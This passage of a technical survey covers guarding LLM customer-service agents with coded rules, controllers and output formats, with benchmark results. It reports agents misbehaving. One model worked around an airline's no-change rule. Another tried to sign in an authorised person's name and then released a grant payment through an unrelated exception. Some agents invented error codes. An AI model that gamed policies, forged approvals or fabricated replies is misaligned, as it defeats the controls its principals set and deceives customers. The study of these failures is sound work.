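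Masks work well when the list of possible actions is short. A transfer call can contain any amount and any of thousands of recipients, so a developer can't list the permitted calls beforehand, but could withhold the whole transfer tool. Yu and colleagues' results suggest that withholding tools makes an agent fail more often. On 16 simulated banking tasks, each attempted three times, their agent succeeded in 79.2% of runs without protection, 70.8% with a guard checking each call, and 58.3% with a filter that removed tools at the start of each task. The filter had removed tools that the tasks turned out to need. The eight-point drop with the guard could be due to chance.

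Replacing an action is riskier when the action is a payment. Sankar and colleagues wrote a search for a permitted call close to the refused one. It found one for 88 of the 252 refusals caused by a wrong argument, usually by changing a refund's destination to the original payment method. The agents never received these repairs, so the test doesn't show whether they would have helped. A bank could use the same method to reduce a $100 payment to the $60 left of a daily limit. But the customer agreed to $100, and John's landlord may not accept $60, so the code would have to offer the new amount to the customer instead of sending it.

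### Results with written policies

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives developers a small language for such rules. Each rule has an event that triggers it, a check and a response. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, the user's son. A new employee might also be named Bob, so the rule has the agent ask the user before paying anyone outside the family. Other responses are to stop, to run a fixed action, or to have the LLM re-examine its plan, and this last response leaves the decision with the model.

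They tested the language on agents including one that controls a household robot. Yu and colleagues converted τ²-bench's airline and shop policies into rules, which they tested on an agent built on Gemma 4 26B. Sankar and colleagues' test covered the airline and the shop as well as the benchmark's telephone company.

| | Rules broken, no guard | Rules broken, guard | Tasks done, no guard | Tasks done, guard |
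|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, robot | up to 79% of hazardous tasks | 0% | 58.6% of safe tasks | 54.3% of safe tasks |
| Yu and colleagues, airline | 66.3% of changes | 2.6% of changes | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Yu and colleagues, shop | 30.8% of changes | 6.9% of changes | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Sankar and colleagues, all three | at least 2.0% of conversations | 0% | 72.7% | 70.9% |

The zeros are weaker evidence than they appear. Wang and colleagues based their robot rules on descriptions of the risks in the test. Sankar and colleagues counted violations with the same rules that the guard enforced, so a zero was almost guaranteed. Yu and colleagues used a separate, hand-written set of rules to count violations, so their remaining 2.6% and 6.9% are more informative.

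The baselines of 66.3% and 2.0% also measure different things. Most of the violations in Yu and colleagues' airline setting were changes the customer had not confirmed. Sankar and colleagues left consent out because they couldn't check it in the unguarded conversations. Yu and colleagues' airline rate without a guard falls from 66.3% to 36.8% if one "yes" is allowed to cover several announced changes.

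Part of the airline's higher success rate probably comes from the agent making fewer changes. In *PolicyGuard*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) count 24 of the 50 airline tasks as ones where the agent should refuse what the customer wants, so an agent that never changed a booking could pass up to 48% of them. Yu and colleagues' guarded agent passed 47.6% and made 116 changes in 250 conversations, compared with 353 for the unguarded one. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, the guarded version passed 46.8% after making only 28 changes. Fewer changes can't explain the improvement at the shop, where the guarded agent made almost as many changes as the unguarded one and broke far fewer rules.

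Kang and colleagues report the two kinds of task separately. They tested IBM's ToolGuard, which turns a company policy into Python checks on each tool, and their own PolicyGuard, in which a second model reads the conversation before each change. The table shows the share of airline tasks that an agent completed in all four attempts.

| Agent | Tasks | No guard | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
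| GPT 5.4 | All | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| GPT 5.4 | Change needed | 19% | 19% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | All | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Change needed | 50% | 19% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | All | 48% | 44% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Change needed | 23% | 12% | 23% |

ToolGuard made Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the three agents, much worse at helping customers who were entitled to a change. Claude's successes fell from 13 to 5 of the 26 tasks that needed one. ToolGuard blocked 71% to 79% of the changes the agents proposed, compared with 37% to 58% for PolicyGuard. Kang and colleagues were testing a competitor's system, and 26 tasks is a small sample, but the drop is hard to explain by chance alone.

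Yu and colleagues looked for wrong refusals directly by having a stronger model judge 109 calls that their guard would have refused in conversations the unguarded agent had completed successfully. The stronger model rated 57 of the calls acceptable. In 48 of those, the dispute was again about whether one "yes" can cover several changes. The researchers checked the remaining cases against the records and found four refusals in the sample that were plainly wrong.

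### When the record is wrong

The transfer guard's decision is only as reliable as whatever filled in the record. If the model can write to the record, it can in effect approve its own payment, even when every rule works as written. Suppose the customer answers the read-back with "Yes, but what are the fees?" The model may store that as a confirmation. The details match, so the guard allows the payment too soon, much as in Rasa's test conversation.

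Some frameworks allow this by design. *SHERPA* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework for running LLMs inside state machines, where code can test a condition before moving to the next state. But the condition may refer to a store that also holds the results of earlier LLM steps. That does little harm when the task is to count objects in a picture, one of the paper's examples, but such a condition would be a poor basis for releasing money.

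Sankar and colleagues found such errors even though their agent couldn't write to the record. A separate model call stood in for a confirmation screen, and it sometimes produced a wrong confirmation. In one case, the stored approval left out the payment limit the user had set. A computer-checked proof shows that their guard admits only what its rules permit, but they state that the proof doesn't cover turning free conversation into a record of consent.

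### Who may fill in the record?

A database is the safest source because nothing the model generates changes the facts it supplies. The bank's systems can supply the balance, the payees and the result of an identity check. But no database contains the answer a customer has just given the agent. Kang and colleagues found that 29 of 43 requirements in the airline policy depended on the conversation or on earlier tool results.

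A guard that receives only the proposed call can't enforce those requirements reliably, however sophisticated its code is, because the call doesn't contain the information needed to check them. The call for $100 to John Abbott is identical whether the customer said "yes" or "wait", so the guard must either allow both or refuse both. If 90% of such calls follow a real agreement, allowing them all is wrong 10% of the time and refusing them all is wrong 90% of the time.

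The code could instead take facts from the customer's own messages, as GRACE does for a visitor's budget. Yu and colleagues' guard accepts only tool results and the user's words, so an approval invented by the agent doesn't count, but code still has to interpret the user's words. In their tests outside τ²-bench, one rule looked for verbs such as "update" or "pay" to decide whether the user had requested a change. It refused a legitimate request to "add an event" because "add" wasn't on its list. The same version of the guard treated a number in a user's message as the name of a file. It refused to let the agent delete file 11, as the user wanted, and the agent then deleted file 1, although the user had written "1" only as an item number in a list.

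A search for "yes" would also match "Yes, but what are the fees?" A separate model can more often distinguish that reply from agreement. PolicyGuard gives a second model the full conversation, the policy and a checklist for the tool, and the model either approves the call or lists what is missing. Kang and colleagues also tested a version without the checklist. When the second model in that version didn't receive the conversation, the agent completed none of its 104 attempts at tasks that needed a change, compared with 26% when the model did receive it.

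Using a separate reader seems to help. When GPT 5.4 reviewed its own proposed calls with the same policy and checklist, it completed 50% of the airline tasks in all four attempts, compared with 58% when a second copy of GPT 5.4 did the checking, a difference of four tasks out of 50. But when Yu and colleagues built a similar reader, conversations took 74% longer than with their coded guard, and task success didn't differ significantly.

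The bank can use different sources for different facts, taking identity and balance from its databases and consent from a confirmation button. A separate model could still read the conversation before a payment and refuse the payment, but not approve it. If that model misses the question about fees, the payment still doesn't go through, because the customer hasn't pressed the button. If it flags a problem where there is none, the customer has to answer one more question.

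### What no precondition covers

These guards check tool calls, so they don't control what the agent tells the customer. If the model promises a refund that the bank doesn't offer, no rule fires until it tries to pay the refund. In a second test, Sankar and colleagues exposed guarded agents to malicious instructions. In all 289 cases where harm still occurred, the guard had allowed no call that changed anything, and the harm was in the text of the reply, such as a misreported bill.

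Other requirements do concern actions, but a developer can't reduce them to fields. A bank may instruct its staff to treat customers fairly. Code can check that two customers paid the same fee, but not whether it was fair to charge someone who misunderstood the product because the agent explained it badly. Even the rule "list the details before asking for a yes" was too vague for Yu and colleagues to test in code, since a complete list can still be confusing.

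Intent is the hardest thing for payment rules to check. Suppose a fraudster has persuaded a customer to move their savings to a "safe account". The customer has proved their identity, has enough money and confirms the transfer, so the guard allows it. An employee, or a model that reads the conversation, might notice that the customer sounds frightened and mentions someone on the other line. A rule that delays large payments to new payees would catch some of these cases, but it would also delay legitimate payments such as house deposits.

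### From policy text to code

Somebody also has to turn the bank's written policy into rules, and LLMs now do much of this work. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write rules for the household robot. About 96% of what the rules flagged was hazardous, but the rules missed 29% of the hazards.

Some errors make a rule useless or harmful. Yu and colleagues' model turned a shop's instruction to authenticate the customer first into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that authenticate customers, until the customer was authenticated. The system could therefore never have used any tool. Their software catches such mistakes by comparing each rule with the list of tools and their arguments. When they switched off all the checks, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 shop rules could never have worked.

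A workable rule can still be the opposite of the policy. A telephone company's policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the model produced a rule against requesting payment while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying the rule over old conversations. It would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in the successful ones. A bank with a year of recorded transfers could test a new rule the same way before applying it to customers.

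Replaying old conversations won't reveal a missing rule. In Yu and colleagues' shop, more than half of the remaining violations fell under two clauses that their software had never converted into rules. Sankar and colleagues had a model draft their 45 rules and then corrected them by hand, but they warn that their proofs don't catch mistakes made at that stage.

Human review can also miss errors. The airline's policy doesn't let customers change basic economy flights, but it does let them pay for a better cabin on the same flights. Yu and colleagues' generated rule blocked both. The hand-written rule they used to check it did too, so comparing the two sets of rules didn't reveal the error. They found it only when they checked individual refused calls against the policy.

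## Does a rule work better as advice or as an executed decision?

A veto can stop a payment, but it can't make an agent ask a question it has skipped. To get the question asked, a bank can either put a rule in the model's instructions as advice or have code send the question. Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents*, compared these options by giving one model the same policy both ways on the same customer service tasks.

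They observe that an agent's wording changes in every conversation, but the choices behind it recur. They therefore work out the best choices before any conversation begins, and a controller written in ordinary code carries them out. The LLM writes only the turns where the controller's recorded state doesn't determine the reply. They call an LLM run this way a Bellman language model, after Richard Bellman, whose equation defines the best move in each state.

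### Solving a decision before the conversation

Their main test uses the telephone company in τ²-bench. In their worked example, a customer can't send picture messages, and there are only three possible causes: the customer is abroad with roaming off, the phone is in airplane mode, or its settings restrict it to the old 2G network. The agent has one check for each fault, which both finds and fixes it. The method has four steps.

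1. **Read turns into states.** Simple text-matching rules reduce each conversation to the facts that the next move depends on, such as which checks the agent has made and whether picture messages work yet. "I'm in France this week" and "I'm travelling" both become "abroad".

2. **Count outcomes.** The developer counts how often each fault occurred in past cases and how many customer turns each check took. The example has eight past cases, and some customers had several faults.

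| Check | Cases with the fault | Probability | Customer turns | Probability per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel and roaming | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Airplane mode | 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Network setting | 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 |

3. **Solve.** The solver puts the check with the highest probability per turn first. A conversation ends once the customer's last fault is gone. In this order, the four customers with the network fault need all three checks, or four turns each. Three customers have only the roaming fault and need one turn each, and the remaining customer needs two. That makes 16 + 3 + 2 = 21 turns, compared with 22 to 30 for the other five orders.

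4. **Run.** The controller reads each new message into the state. If the state determines the reply, the controller sends a template or makes a tool call. If the customer asks something else, such as where to find a setting, the LLM answers, and the controller then reads that answer into the state as well. The controller also stops the LLM from handing the customer to an employee while useful checks remain, up to three times per conversation.

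Sorting by probability per turn is exact when there is only one fault. With several faults it is an approximation, though it picks the best order here. Other tasks need the full Bellman equation that NJFun used to value its actions, but with costs in place of rewards. When something important is hidden, the calculation uses a belief state.

The real telephone controller has 14 checks. It follows the three stages of the company's troubleshooting guide and sorts the checks within each stage. The 1,721 training conversations contained 18,254 different agent messages, but the policy needed to distinguish only 69 states, and no new ones appeared in the last 179 conversations. If 1.7% of similar conversations reached a new state, the chance of seeing none in 179 would be about 5% (0.983¹⁷⁹), so we can be about 95% confident that the true share is lower. Of the 965 test conversations, 2 reached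 a new state.

### The same policy in the prompt and in code

Vatsa and Eiers then tested several agents on 114 new tasks about picture messages. The "checklist" gave the model the solved order of checks and the steps of each procedure. The templates added the exact wording the controller would send. "Thinking" means the model generated step-by-step reasoning before replying.

| Agent | Tasks solved, of 114 | Model calls per conversation |
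|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B alone | 31 | 18.4 |
| Qwen with the checklist | 69 | 23.1 |
| Qwen with the checklist and templates | 99 | 19.4 |
| Qwen with thinking | 62 | 18.7 |
| Qwen with thinking and the checklist | 103 | 19.5 |
| Controller with Qwen | 102 | 4.9 |
| Controller with Qwen, thinking on its own turns | 112 | 0.76 |
| Controller with no model | 90 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 alone | 111 | 17.0 |
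| Controller with Claude Opus 5.5 | 113 | 0.61 |

Executing the policy solved 33 more tasks than the bare checklist did, but not all of that gain can be credited to execution, because the controller also had the templates and could block early handovers. With the templates in its prompt, Qwen came within three tasks of the controller, and with thinking and the checklist it solved one more task than the controller. Sufficiently detailed advice can therefore match execution on accuracy, but it takes more compute because the model still has to generate every turn.

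When Qwen worked alone, it gave up in 76 of its 83 failed conversations, handing the customer to an employee while the policy still had steps left to try. In one test conversation, it fixed the airplane mode and the network setting but never asked whether the customer was abroad before telling them it had run out of standard steps. Even when Vatsa and Eiers gave Qwen perfect advice, the benchmark's own list of the actions each task required, it failed eight tasks.

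The solved order contributed little. A controller that made the checks in random order solved 97 tasks, and one that followed the order in the troubleshooting guide solved 103. The benefit came from making every relevant check, so a hand-written loop through the guide would probably have been just as accurate.

The calculation mattered more in a test of stock ordering, where the solved policy scored 0.625 without a language model and the best single published method scored 0.538. About half of the gain came from better forecasts of demand and delivery, and the rest came from better ordering decisions. On 60 of these problems, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.560 when it saw an older rule's recommendation before each order and 0.559 when it didn't, while the solved policy scored 0.598. The older rule was much weaker than the solved policy, so this doesn't show how Opus would have used better advice.

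The telephone results also depend on which model plays the customer. In the table above, it was another copy of Qwen. When Opus played the customer instead, Qwen with thinking and the checklist solved all 114 tasks, so the controller's accuracy advantage over good advice could disappear with a different customer.

The controller also handled faults that were absent from its training. In another test, each of 60 tasks contained one such fault, and Opus again played the customer. Qwen solved 40.0% of the tasks in all three attempts on its own and 93.3% with the controller. This worked because the troubleshooting guide already listed a check for every fault. The controller had no estimate of how common the new faults were, so it put their checks last, but it still reached them. It would have had no check for a fault missing from the guide.

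*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also found that telephone support consists mostly of following procedures. It describes a program compiled from a stronger model's recorded work, which can write a small model's reasoning or check its proposed actions. On τ²-bench's telephone tasks, the program raised an 8-billion-parameter Granite model's score from 43.0% to 91.2%. Three larger models scored between 93.3% and 94.4% with the same program, so the choice of model made little difference once the program supplied the procedure.

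### Training and suggestions

A developer can also train the policy into the model. Vatsa and Eiers fine-tuned Qwen on 207 conversations in which Opus had solved the customer's problem. They compared the fine-tuned model with the original model plus an improved controller on a different set of 114 tasks. The fine-tuned model solved 100 tasks with 17.6 model calls per conversation, and the original model with the controller solved 109 with 1.5. Qwen solved 31 without fine-tuning or the controller in a rerun the same day.

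Training therefore taught Qwen much of what Opus did well, but the trained model still had to generate every reply. If the bank changed its policy, it would also have to train the model again. With a controller, the bank would edit the code, or change a cost and solve again.

Advice did worst in an experiment with a coding agent that fixed problems in SymPy, an open-source mathematics library. A controller suggested when the agent should stop working, and the agent followed only 6.5% of the suggestions. The number of tokens (pieces of text that the model reads or generates) fell by 9.1% with these suggestions and by 36.5% when code stopped the agent instead.

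However, the agent may have been right to ignore many of the suggestions. More than half of the saving from executed stops came from 12 runs that ended at the first step. The success rate was 40.0% with executed stops and 43.3% without the controller, but the sample was too small to tell whether the stops lowered it.

### Which decisions can code take over?

Before building a controller, a developer can estimate how much of the model's work it could take over. Vatsa and Eiers replay a draft controller over recorded conversations and measure the "decidable share", the proportion of turns whose content the controller's state already determines.

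The figure was 98% for Opus's telephone conversations and 76% to 80% for Qwen's, but only 15% to 22% for the coding agent. A telephone agent's turn is often an account lookup or a standard question. The coding agent has to write a new patch, and most of its decidable turns reran a test it had already written.

The saving from a controller depends on this share. If a decision made by the model costs one call, the controller makes deciding cheaper by a factor of

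R = 1 / (B/(NT) + ρ + f + a)

- B is the cost of building the controller, measured in model calls.
- N is the number of conversations and T is the number of decisions in each.
- ρ is the cost of reading one turn into the state.
- f is the share of decisions that still go to the model.
- a is the share of the controller's decisions that the model double-checks.

With heavy traffic, B/(NT) becomes negligible. If reading is nearly free and the model checks nothing, R is about 1/f. Deciding is then five times cheaper if the decidable share is 80%, but only 1.25 times cheaper if it is 20%.

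The coding results fit this pattern. The final controller solved 19 of 63 attempts, compared with 14 for the agent alone, which isn't a significant difference. A simple rule that stopped the agent at its first passing test also solved 19.

A high decidable share doesn't show that the controller's choices are right. The controller's exact next move matched Opus's in only 55% to 61% of turns, even though it had enough information to send something in 98%. In telephone support, the two could make the same checks in different orders and both succeed. In a bank, some disagreements would matter more. Text-matching rules may find "$100" and "John" in a message and miss "but only if his rent hasn't gone through", and the turn would still count as decidable. The bank would need to read the turns where the controller and the model disagree, as well as count the decidable ones.

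The telephone results also may not carry over to payments. τ²-bench's shop tasks are a closer comparison, because changing a shopper's order is more like making a transfer than finding a fault in a phone is. On those tasks, Qwen alone solved 66 of 80 attempts, and the three controllers each solved between 61 and 66. The shop's controller left the LLM to match items and payment methods, and Qwen could already do most of the tasks.

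### Using a procedure to guide the model's plan

A written procedure can also guide the model's planning without determining the final choice. *ChatSOP* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that follows a standard operating procedure, drawn as a graph of agent actions and customer states. To activate a credit card, for example, the agent verifies the customer's identity, offers the activation and has the customer set a password.

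Before each reply, the agent searches through possible continuations of the conversation using Monte Carlo tree search. It repeats four steps:

- It selects a promising continuation, favouring ones that have scored well or that it has rarely tried.
- It adds possible next moves, drawn from the nearby part of the procedure and from the LLM's own suggestions.
- It simulates how the conversation might go on.
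- It uses the result to update the scores of the moves that led there.

The agent then takes the move with the highest score. That score comes from the LLM's judgment of whether a move is logical. The published formula also has a term for completing the task, but the experiments gave it a weight of zero.

The researchers compared this search with an agent that had no procedure and one that had the procedure in its prompt. The table shows how often each chose the recorded action in 931 test conversations.

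| Model | No procedure | Procedure in the prompt | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 31.8% | 38.7% | 46.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 48.6% | 63.2% | 76.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 65.4% | 52.2% | 78.4% |
| GPT-4o | 69.6% | 82.1% | 86.4% |

Putting the procedure in the prompt helped most of the models but made Llama 3 70B worse. Guided search did best with every model, although all the models are now old. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of the procedure's constraints from that of the extra computation. Llama 3 70B achieved 41% of its goals with guided search, 39% with a different search method that used the same procedure, and 22% with the procedure in the prompt.

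The search also raised the cost of a turn from about $0.06 to $0.46. Vatsa and Eiers's controller reduces costs because it plans once, beforehand. ChatSOP plans again at every turn, which lets it consider moves that the procedure leaves out. For instance, when a customer hesitated over an invitation to a golf event, the agent with the procedure in its prompt said goodbye. The guided search produced another attempt at persuasion, though a bank might prefer an agent that says goodbye.

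### How closely does the model follow advice?

A rule given as advice works only as far as the model follows it. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) measured this in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* Their agents worked through a project plan while a simulated user asked for steps out of order, cancelled one and mentioned finished work again. Each agent had to complete every available step once and refuse steps that were cancelled or still waiting on other steps.

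Each model received the task's state in four ways: through the conversation alone, as an accurate checklist, as a specific instruction at each turn ("step 10 is already done, do not redo it"), and as that instruction backed by code that blocked forbidden steps. The table shows the share of projects that models completed without error when they worked on 15-step plans without thinking.

| | Qwen3.6-35B | Qwen3-235B | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
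|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 13% | 34% | 69% |
| Accurate checklist | 35% | 54% | 84% |
| Instruction at each turn | 70% | 81% | 94% |
| Instruction and veto | 99% | 98% | 97% |

The two Qwen models gained most from the veto. DeepSeek, the strongest of the three, did almost as well with the instruction alone, falling short by one project out of 32. The scoring somewhat exaggerates the veto's benefit because it counted some replies as violations when the agent had refused a step but quoted the step's code. Without those cases, Qwen3-235B scored 90% with the instruction and 98% with the veto.

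A specific instruction worked better than a checklist because it left less for the model to infer. *PolicyGuide*, whose outside verifier prompts an agent for missing steps, likewise reports an average gain of 20 percentage points in the share of tasks completed on all four attempts.

DeepSeek obeyed all 180 instructions not to perform a step, while the smaller Qwen model obeyed 85.4% and the larger one, Qwen3-235B, obeyed 94.8%. Qwen3-235B still disobeyed at least once in 17% of its projects, because each project contained several such instructions.

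But a model that reliably follows instructions also follows wrong ones. When Zhang and colleagues rephrased the user's requests, the component that matched each request to a step was still right about 98% of the time. Yet Qwen3-235B's success rate fell from 92% to 58% with instructions and from 100% to 78% with the veto. It didn't fall significantly with the checklist or the conversation alone. In most of the new failures, the component had mistaken one step for another, so the agent received an unqualified instruction to skip work that was still due.

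Enforcing a rule can work worse than giving the model no help. In another test, agents had to recognise from free text when it was time to carry out an earlier intention. When code checked whether the time had come and enforced the result, Qwen3.6-35B scored 55%, compared with 63% when it had only the conversation. About 17 of the 22 choices the code blocked in each run were correct.

### What this means for weak and strong models

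A bank with a weaker model should execute the decisions it can make from its records, such as when to ask which John the customer means. A checklist may still help with the turns left to the model, especially if the model reasons before replying. But the bank should test the checklist first, since putting a procedure in the prompt made Llama 3 70B perform worse.

With a strong model, the bank has less accuracy to gain from the controller. Opus solved only two more tasks with the controller than without it, which could be chance. Vatsa and Eiers didn't test Opus with the checklist, but DeepSeek's results suggest that specific advice can do almost as well as a veto when a model reliably follows instructions.

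The better reason to have a controller execute a strong model's routine decisions is to save money and time. In Vatsa and Eiers's later test, the controller cut Opus's cost per conversation from $0.49 to about $0.01, so a controller that cost $1,000 to build would pay for itself after about 2,100 conversations. In their earlier test, the customer's total waiting time fell from 87 seconds to under 4, though part of Opus's delay came from the interface the researchers used.

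Payments need a stricter standard than either average accuracy or cost. DeepSeek followed all 180 instructions, but by the calculation Vatsa and Eiers used for unseen states, its true rate of disobedience could still be as high as 1.7%. The bank could accept that rate for advice about which question to ask first. But 17 violations in every 1,000 attempts would be far too many for the rule that no money moves without the customer's agreement, so code should enforce that rule however capable the model is.

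## What capability is lost when the symbolic layer wins?

Code that enforces a rule does so in every case, even when the model would have chosen a better action. A bank can accept that for payments and still want to know what capability is lost to its other rules. The loss is easy to overlook because a customer who is told "I can't do that" seldom learns that a good solution existed. The loss can take four forms. The agent may fail at requests the rules' author didn't foresee, or be unable to use good solutions that the rules forbid. It may reason less well because its output has to fit a format. The conversation may also become stiff and leave the customer little freedom to lead.

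### Requests nobody wrote a rule for

In a flow chart, every detour needs its own path. If a booking has ten steps and a customer might ask any of four kinds of side question at each one, the designer has to draw 40 paths out and 40 back. CALM's stack makes those paths unnecessary, but only for side questions that someone has written a flow for.

When the rule-based version of the training program for children's helpline volunteers couldn't match a trainee's message to a known type, it fell back on a line tied to the simulated child's current goal, such as "I want you to call my school", whatever the trainee had written. The LLM version replies freely in such cases. Al Owayyed and colleagues had four people rate a sample of its replies, including free ones. The average was 6.30 out of 7, compared with 6.28 for replies that people had written. Allowing free replies didn't reduce quality there,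 but the stakes were lower than in a system where a mistake could send money to the wrong person.

*FLOWAGENT* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tested unforeseen requests. Simulated customers departed from the written procedure by changing or cancelling the request, skipping or going back over steps, or answering a question with something unrelated. The agent works from a list of steps with preconditions. When it books a hospital appointment, for example, it can't look for free slots until it has checked that the department exists. Code shows the model beforehand which steps are unavailable, then blocks any step whose precondition is unmet. Answering a question from outside the procedure has no precondition, so the model can always do it.

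The table shows how often agents built on GPT-4o achieved the customer's main goals, with and without departures.

| | Company's own tasks | With departures | STAR tasks | With departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure in the prompt, as text | 62.5% | 18.0% | 40.2% | 4.6% |
| Procedure in the prompt, as a flow chart | 60.0% | 18.2% | 33.4% | 5.2% |
| FlowAgent | 67.7% | 32.0% | 42.8% | 10.2% |

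On the company's tasks, FlowAgent's success rate fell by more than half, while its partial progress fell from 85% to 75%. The paper calls the decline slight, which fits only the second measure. FlowAgent still handled departures better than the agents without enforced rules. Its rules fix only which steps must come before others, and the model decides everything else.

Shi and colleagues argue that agents with a fully programmed flow are inflexible, but they didn't run one, so the experiment doesn't measure that loss. When they removed the veto from their own system, success on the company's tasks with departures fell by less than 2 points. Removing the advance guidance as well lowered it by another 12, so the guidance seems to account for most of the controls' benefit. However, that test starts from a success rate of 57.3%, and they don't explain why it differs from the 32.0% in their main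 results.

How much freedom a rule takes away also depends on how closely it follows the policy behind it. *PolicyGuide* reports that requirements about the order of steps make up 54.0% of the telephone company's policy in τ²-bench, but only 4.7% of the airline's and 3.6% of the shop's. A flow that makes shoppers answer in a fixed order is therefore much stricter than the shop's policy. *COVENANT* (2026), which builds on FlowAgent and similar systems, reports that the opposite fault is still common, with agents frequently skipping steps in complex written workflows or taking branches the workflows don't support.

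*Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store* (2026) proposes a compromise in which an agent normally runs workflows that a separate team has vetted. When none fits, the agent can improvise while the team prepares a workflow for next time. The customer who made the request gets a quick answer, but with no more protection than an ordinary agent offers. A bank could allow this for a question about exchange rates but make customers wait for a vetted workflow for anything that moves money.

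The worst outcome is a set of rules that permits no honest reply. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026), from JPMorgan Chase, reports that agents in this position fabricate, for example by inventing error codes, and keep doing so once they have started. If an agent has to stay in character, has limited access to data and may not send the customer elsewhere, a single system failure can leave it with no honest reply. The rules should therefore always allow the agent to admit that it can't help and to pass the customer to someone who can.

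### Solutions the rules forbid

τ²-bench expects its airline agent to refuse when a customer asks to change a basic economy flight. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, from November 2025, describes what that model did when a distressed customer needed to fly two days later. Claude's written reasoning combined the upgrade that the airline allows on such tickets with its rule that customers in better cabins can change their flights: upgrade the ticket first, then change the flight. The benchmark scored this as a failure.

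Anthropic has a good case for calling the solution legitimate. The written policy appears to permit each step. The customer pays the fare difference and gets to travel, and the airline earns more than it would by refusing. An experienced employee might well suggest the same thing.

The case against allowing upgrades after plans change is that a basic economy ticket is cheaper because the traveller gives up the right to change it. Suppose an upgrade costs $60 and one traveller in ten has to change plans. If people can upgrade after their plans change, someone who always buys the cheap ticket pays an average of $6 per trip for flexibility instead of $60. Few travellers would then have a reason to pay for flexibility in advance.

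In the model's system card, a longer technical document, Anthropic gives this second reading more weight. It calls the result "an outcome the policy was designed to prevent" and adds that the customer could then downgrade again. The model also found another route, cancelling the booking and making a new one. Anthropic concedes in the announcement that finding clever ways around a constraint could, in other contexts, count as reward hacking, where a model games its rules or objectives.

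The policy is ambiguous on this point. As Cao (2026) explains in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, the policy allows basic economy customers to "change cabin without changing the flights". The last four words may set a condition, which would rule out changing the flight after an upgrade, or may merely describe what a cabin change is. The benchmark's answers conflict. In one task the agent should upgrade the ticket and then change the flight, while in another, under the same clause, it should refuse. A later version, τ³-bench, revised both tasks but kept the opposite answers and left the policy unchanged.

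Cao found such ambiguities in seven of the 50 airline tasks. GPT-5 succeeded in 32.1% of its attempts at those seven and 64.5% of its attempts at the rest, while the success rates of two weaker models were only about 5 points lower on the ambiguous tasks. GPT-5 was the most likely of the three to look for workarounds. Seven tasks is a small sample, but the pattern suggests that a fixed idea of the right answer can penalise a capable model most.

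Only the airline knows which reading it wants, and it can state that in the policy. When Anthropic changed the policy to say that it was meant to prevent any route to a changed flight, the model stopped using the workaround. A guard written in code needs the same precision. If it only refuses flight changes on basic economy tickets, it would allow the workaround, because the upgraded ticket is no longer basic economy. The guard has to check which cabin the customer originally booked to prevent this. If the airline wants to allow the workaround, it could add a rule that offers the upgrade, so that every customer hears about it and not only those whose agent happens to think of it.

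The same ingenuity is alarming when the rule protects a payment. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) describes a run in which Gemma 4 12B had to pay out a research grant. The payment needed two signatures but had only one. The agent first tried to sign in the name of an authorised person, which the tool rejected. After a second reminder to carry on, it released the money through an exception meant for re-sending payments that the bank had returned, although it had just written out what the exception was for. The agent could not plausibly have been serving its employer. When the user stated the rule directly, instead of leaving it in an internal document, the same model did not release the money despite six reminders.

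Better drafting can't always prevent a rule about text from blocking permitted outputs. For some policies, no program can decide in every case whether an output complies. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that any guard that blocks everything such a policy forbids must also block infinitely many permitted outputs. This result doesn't apply to a rule that names forbidden actions, because a monitor that sees every action and can stop it enforces the rule exactly. The bank can therefore stop every transfer above a limit without blocking any below it, although exact enforcement doesn't show whether the limit was sensible.

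### Reasoning inside a fixed format

The bank's code needs a model's output in a format it can parse, usually JSON, a standard text format for named values. Constrained decoding guarantees this by ruling out, at each step, any token that would break the format, using a mask like the one in Hybrid Code Networks.

Researchers have disagreed about whether restricting a model's output format makes it reason worse. In *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), Tam and colleagues reported lower accuracy when models had to reason within a JSON format. The software company .txt responded in *Say What You Mean* (2024) that the constrained and unconstrained settings had been compared unfairly. *CRANE* (2025), by Banerjee and colleagues, then proved that some restrictive formats reduce what a model can express if they leave no room for reasoning.

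Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, separate the mask from everything else that changes when a developer asks for JSON. Suppose a model has finished reasoning and gives a probability of 0.6 to the right number, 0.2 to wrong numbers and 0.2 to replies that aren't numbers. A mask that allows only numbers raises the right answer's probability to 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75. In general,

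P_masked(y\*) = P(y\*) / Z\*

- y\* is the right answer.
- P(y\*) is its probability without the mask.
- Z\* is the share of probability that the mask leaves at each step on the way to y\*, multiplied over all the steps.

If the mask permits the right answer and the reasoning before that answer stays the same, the mask can't make the right answer less likely, because Z\* can't exceed 1.

Their experiments with open models gave similar results. With the same prompt and format, masked answers were consistently at least as accurate as unmasked ones. Masks that also excluded impossible answers, such as three letters where the task required four, helped most. Restricting the reasoning was riskier. Forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" usually helped, but lowered one model's accuracy by 6.6% on a mathematics competition.

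*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the total effect of asking for a format. The table shows the average change on science questions, mathematics and logic puzzles when models had to put both their reasoning and their answer into a format in a single step.

| | Accuracy in free text | Format requested | Format also enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
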